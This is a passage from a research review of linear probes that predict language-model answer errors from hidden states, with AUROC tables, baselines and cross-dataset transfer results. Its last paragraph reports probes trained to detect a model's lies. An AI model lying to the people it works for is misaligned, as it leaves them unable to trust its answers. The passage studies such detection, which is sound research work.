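| HotpotQA | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.83 |
| Math | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.95 |
| Winobias | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.57 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.91 | 0.62 / 0.93 |

The paper's main comparison covers only the two instruction-tuned models, and the probe performs best throughout. For the two base models, however, it has no real lead on TriviaQA. Instruction tuning may distort a model's token probabilities while leaving its hidden states more informative, much as label noise affected the image classifier, but this experiment does not isolate the cause.

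The large lead on Winobias may arise because the probe recognises sentences in which the right answer contradicts a gender stereotype. Language models often fail on these sentences, so recognising them would be enough to detect errors well on this dataset, without any general signal of correctness.

The wording of an answer can also reveal errors. Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.02, so reversing the score would give 0.98, far above the probe's 0.84. Such an extreme figure suggests that some superficial feature, perhaps which of the three labels the model gave, almost determined whether the answer was right.

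#### A stronger baseline

A single probability is a weak baseline for a probe with thousands of inputs, so Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a second metamodel on everything except the hidden states. Its inputs include the probabilities of the four answer letters, the agreement among repeated answers, and the text of the question and the chosen option. The probe uses the activations at the answer letter, 70% of the way through the network. The test has about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, and each language model got just over 300 wrong.

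| Model | Output and text | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

For Qwen, adding the hidden states to the full baseline raised AUROC by 0.029, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.039. This slightly overstates their value, because the six features based on probabilities and repeated answers scored 0.826 by themselves, better than the full baseline. When Li and colleagues removed those six features, the baseline fell to 0.568 and the apparent gain from hidden states grew to 0.257, although the probe was almost the same.

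Llama usually explained its answers, but the original baseline did not use the explanations. Adding them to the baseline reduced the hidden states' gain from 0.060 to 0.039. The gain is still well above zero, so the hidden states add information on this dataset. Li and colleagues did not test whether the gain carries over to other datasets.

### Results on other datasets

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROC values were above 0.5, but they were rarely higher than those of a score based on the answer tokens' logits, which requires no training. The probes' results on other datasets may therefore not indicate a general signal of correctness.

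Their way of measuring transfer also favours the probe. They count an AUROC of 0.30 as 0.70 because the signal may be reversed in the new dataset, but someone using the probe without labelled examples from that dataset would not know to reverse it.

The exceptions were mostly between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all test factual recall, and among datasets that test common-sense reasoning.

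*U-Space* (2026) reports similar losses for trained detectors on newer datasets, and checks whether answer length contributes to transfer. One detector, trained on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, had an AUROC of 0.745 on that dataset and 0.692 on TriviaQA. After matching for answer length, these fell to 0.714 and 0.524, so nearly all of the detector's advantage over chance on TriviaQA came from length. The best detector trained on MMLU-Pro transferred better. Its AUROC was 0.815 on MMLU-Pro and averaged 0.760 on three other datasets, and these fell to 0.786 and 0.687 after matching.

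#### A probe that transferred between factual datasets

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found better transfer with a simpler probe, which they applied at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the others, and took the difference w between the two averages. The score for a new question is

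(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, choosing the layer and fitting w on TriviaQA.

Their strongest baselines were models that predict errors from an embedding of the question, a vector that represents its text and has no connection to the model being tested. On TriviaQA, one of these did slightly better than the probe. On other datasets, the probe's AUROC was higher than the best baseline's by the following amounts, depending on the model:

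| Test questions | Probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Birth years of notable people | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Countries of cities | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.28 to 0.39 |

On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the probe performed close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may correspond to different directions in the activations. But the probe had its largest lead on simple arithmetic, so arithmetic alone can't explain the poor result. The probe may instead do poorly because success on a word problem depends on several steps that the model has yet to perform when the question ends.

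These results are consistent with those of Orgad and colleagues, who also saw transfer between factual datasets. They do not show an advantage over token probability, because the answer has no tokens yet at that point and the study does not include that baseline.

### A general signal or features of the dataset

The probes may succeed because language models represent correctness in the same way whatever the task, or because the probes learn which topics, question types or answer formats tend to go with errors in their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues against a shared representation, because linear probes trained on one task failed on others and the directions learned on different tasks were unrelated.

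Failed transfer does not rule out a shared signal, however. Suppose two independent signals each have a standard deviation of 1 within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. The first is general, and averages 1 higher for correct answers in every dataset. The second reflects topic, averaging 1 higher for correct answers in dataset A but 1 lower in dataset B. The best linear probe for A adds the two signals, with these results:

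| Probe | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both signals | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| General signal only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A probe trained on A thus drops to chance on B, even though a signal that works on both is available. Training on A does not favor that signal over one that works only on A.

Several results suggest that probes use features of the question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, compared with 0.85 at the answer. The model had not yet produced an answer at the end of the question, so much of the probe's success must come from how hard the question is for the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with baselines that use the question's text and category. For predicting correctness, the hidden states added 2.4 percentage points across all questions but scored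 2.5 points lower than the best baseline on obscure ones. Both differences are within the noise between test splits.

Features of the answer can be just as misleading. In a second test by Li and colleagues, the models had to name catalogue identifiers for software weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The probe for Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.944, but a model given only the identifiers reached 0.983. The same identifiers occurred in the training and test data, so either detector could have memorised which ones were invented.

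#### Comparing answers to the same question

Difficulty and topic can't explain a preference between two answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one that their probe rated most likely to be correct. The table shows the resulting accuracy on TriviaQA:

| Model | Usual answer | Most frequent of 30 | Chosen by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 65% | 62% |
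| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 71% | 73% |

Choosing answers with the probe beat choosing the most frequent answer only for the two instruction-tuned models, the same two for which the probe had beaten token probability. These gains suggest that the probe uses some information about the answer itself. However, some of the gains come from questions that the model usually refuses to answer, where picking any real answer over a refusal can help. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of choosing the sampled answer with the highest token probability.

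*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Surface features predicted correctness across questions about as well as hidden states did, but hidden states still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model's own answers on the benchmarks tested, so disagreement between the two could signal an error. But the first probe was trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, so part of its advantage may come from learning the task rather than from answers the model had already computed.

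### Questions outside the model's knowledge

The closest equivalent of an unknown class is a question about something that happened after the model's training data ended. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes such questions. A probe separated them from other questions with a score of 98.2%, but features of the text alone scored 94.0% to 95.2%, mainly because the questions mention a year. The paper treats this result as a check on that cue, not as evidence about the model's internal state.

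This test only partly resembles open-set rejection. As with an unknown class, the training data cannot contain the answer, but a language model can refuse or guess correctly, unlike a classifier given an unknown class. The probe also learned from labelled examples of questions about recent events, which is like training a detector on the same source of unknowns as the test. A closer equivalent would train a probe only on errors about older events, then add questions about recent events to the test without mentioning a date.

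In experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, some models answered "I don't know" without being told that they could, and these answers correlated strongly with the probe's score. This suggests that the probe responds to a lack of knowledge as well as to errors, although a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacked the answer.

A question can also be unanswerable because it leaves out necessary information. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models to detect such questions and tested them on other datasets. The probes transferred when the questions in both datasets were unanswerable for the same reason. AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between sets of mathematical problems with missing information, and 0.77 to 0.90 between two datasets in which a passage lacks the answer. This tests the probes on an unseen source, but on a narrower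 kind of unknown, because even a model with perfect knowledge could not answer these questions.

### Training on several datasets

If a probe fails because it relies on features specific to one dataset, training on several should help, since features that change direction between datasets cancel out. In the example with two signals, training on equal amounts of A and B would leave only the general signal. AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76 on A but rise from 0.50 to 0.76 on B.

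*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) tested this remedy by training on many datasets and evaluating on tasks left out of training. A probe based on the difference between averages, like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, beat two baselines on seven of eight test datasets. Logistic regression did better when the test data were closer to the training data, but slightly worse on new tasks, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

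*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a larger improvement with Llama-3.3-70B, in probes that detect false statements and lies rather than mistaken answers. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own domain, but a probe trained on one type of lying scored about 0.28 on a different group of datasets, well below chance. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, so one direction can fit them all. But every test domain was also in the training data, so this result doesn't show that the probe would work on a new domain.
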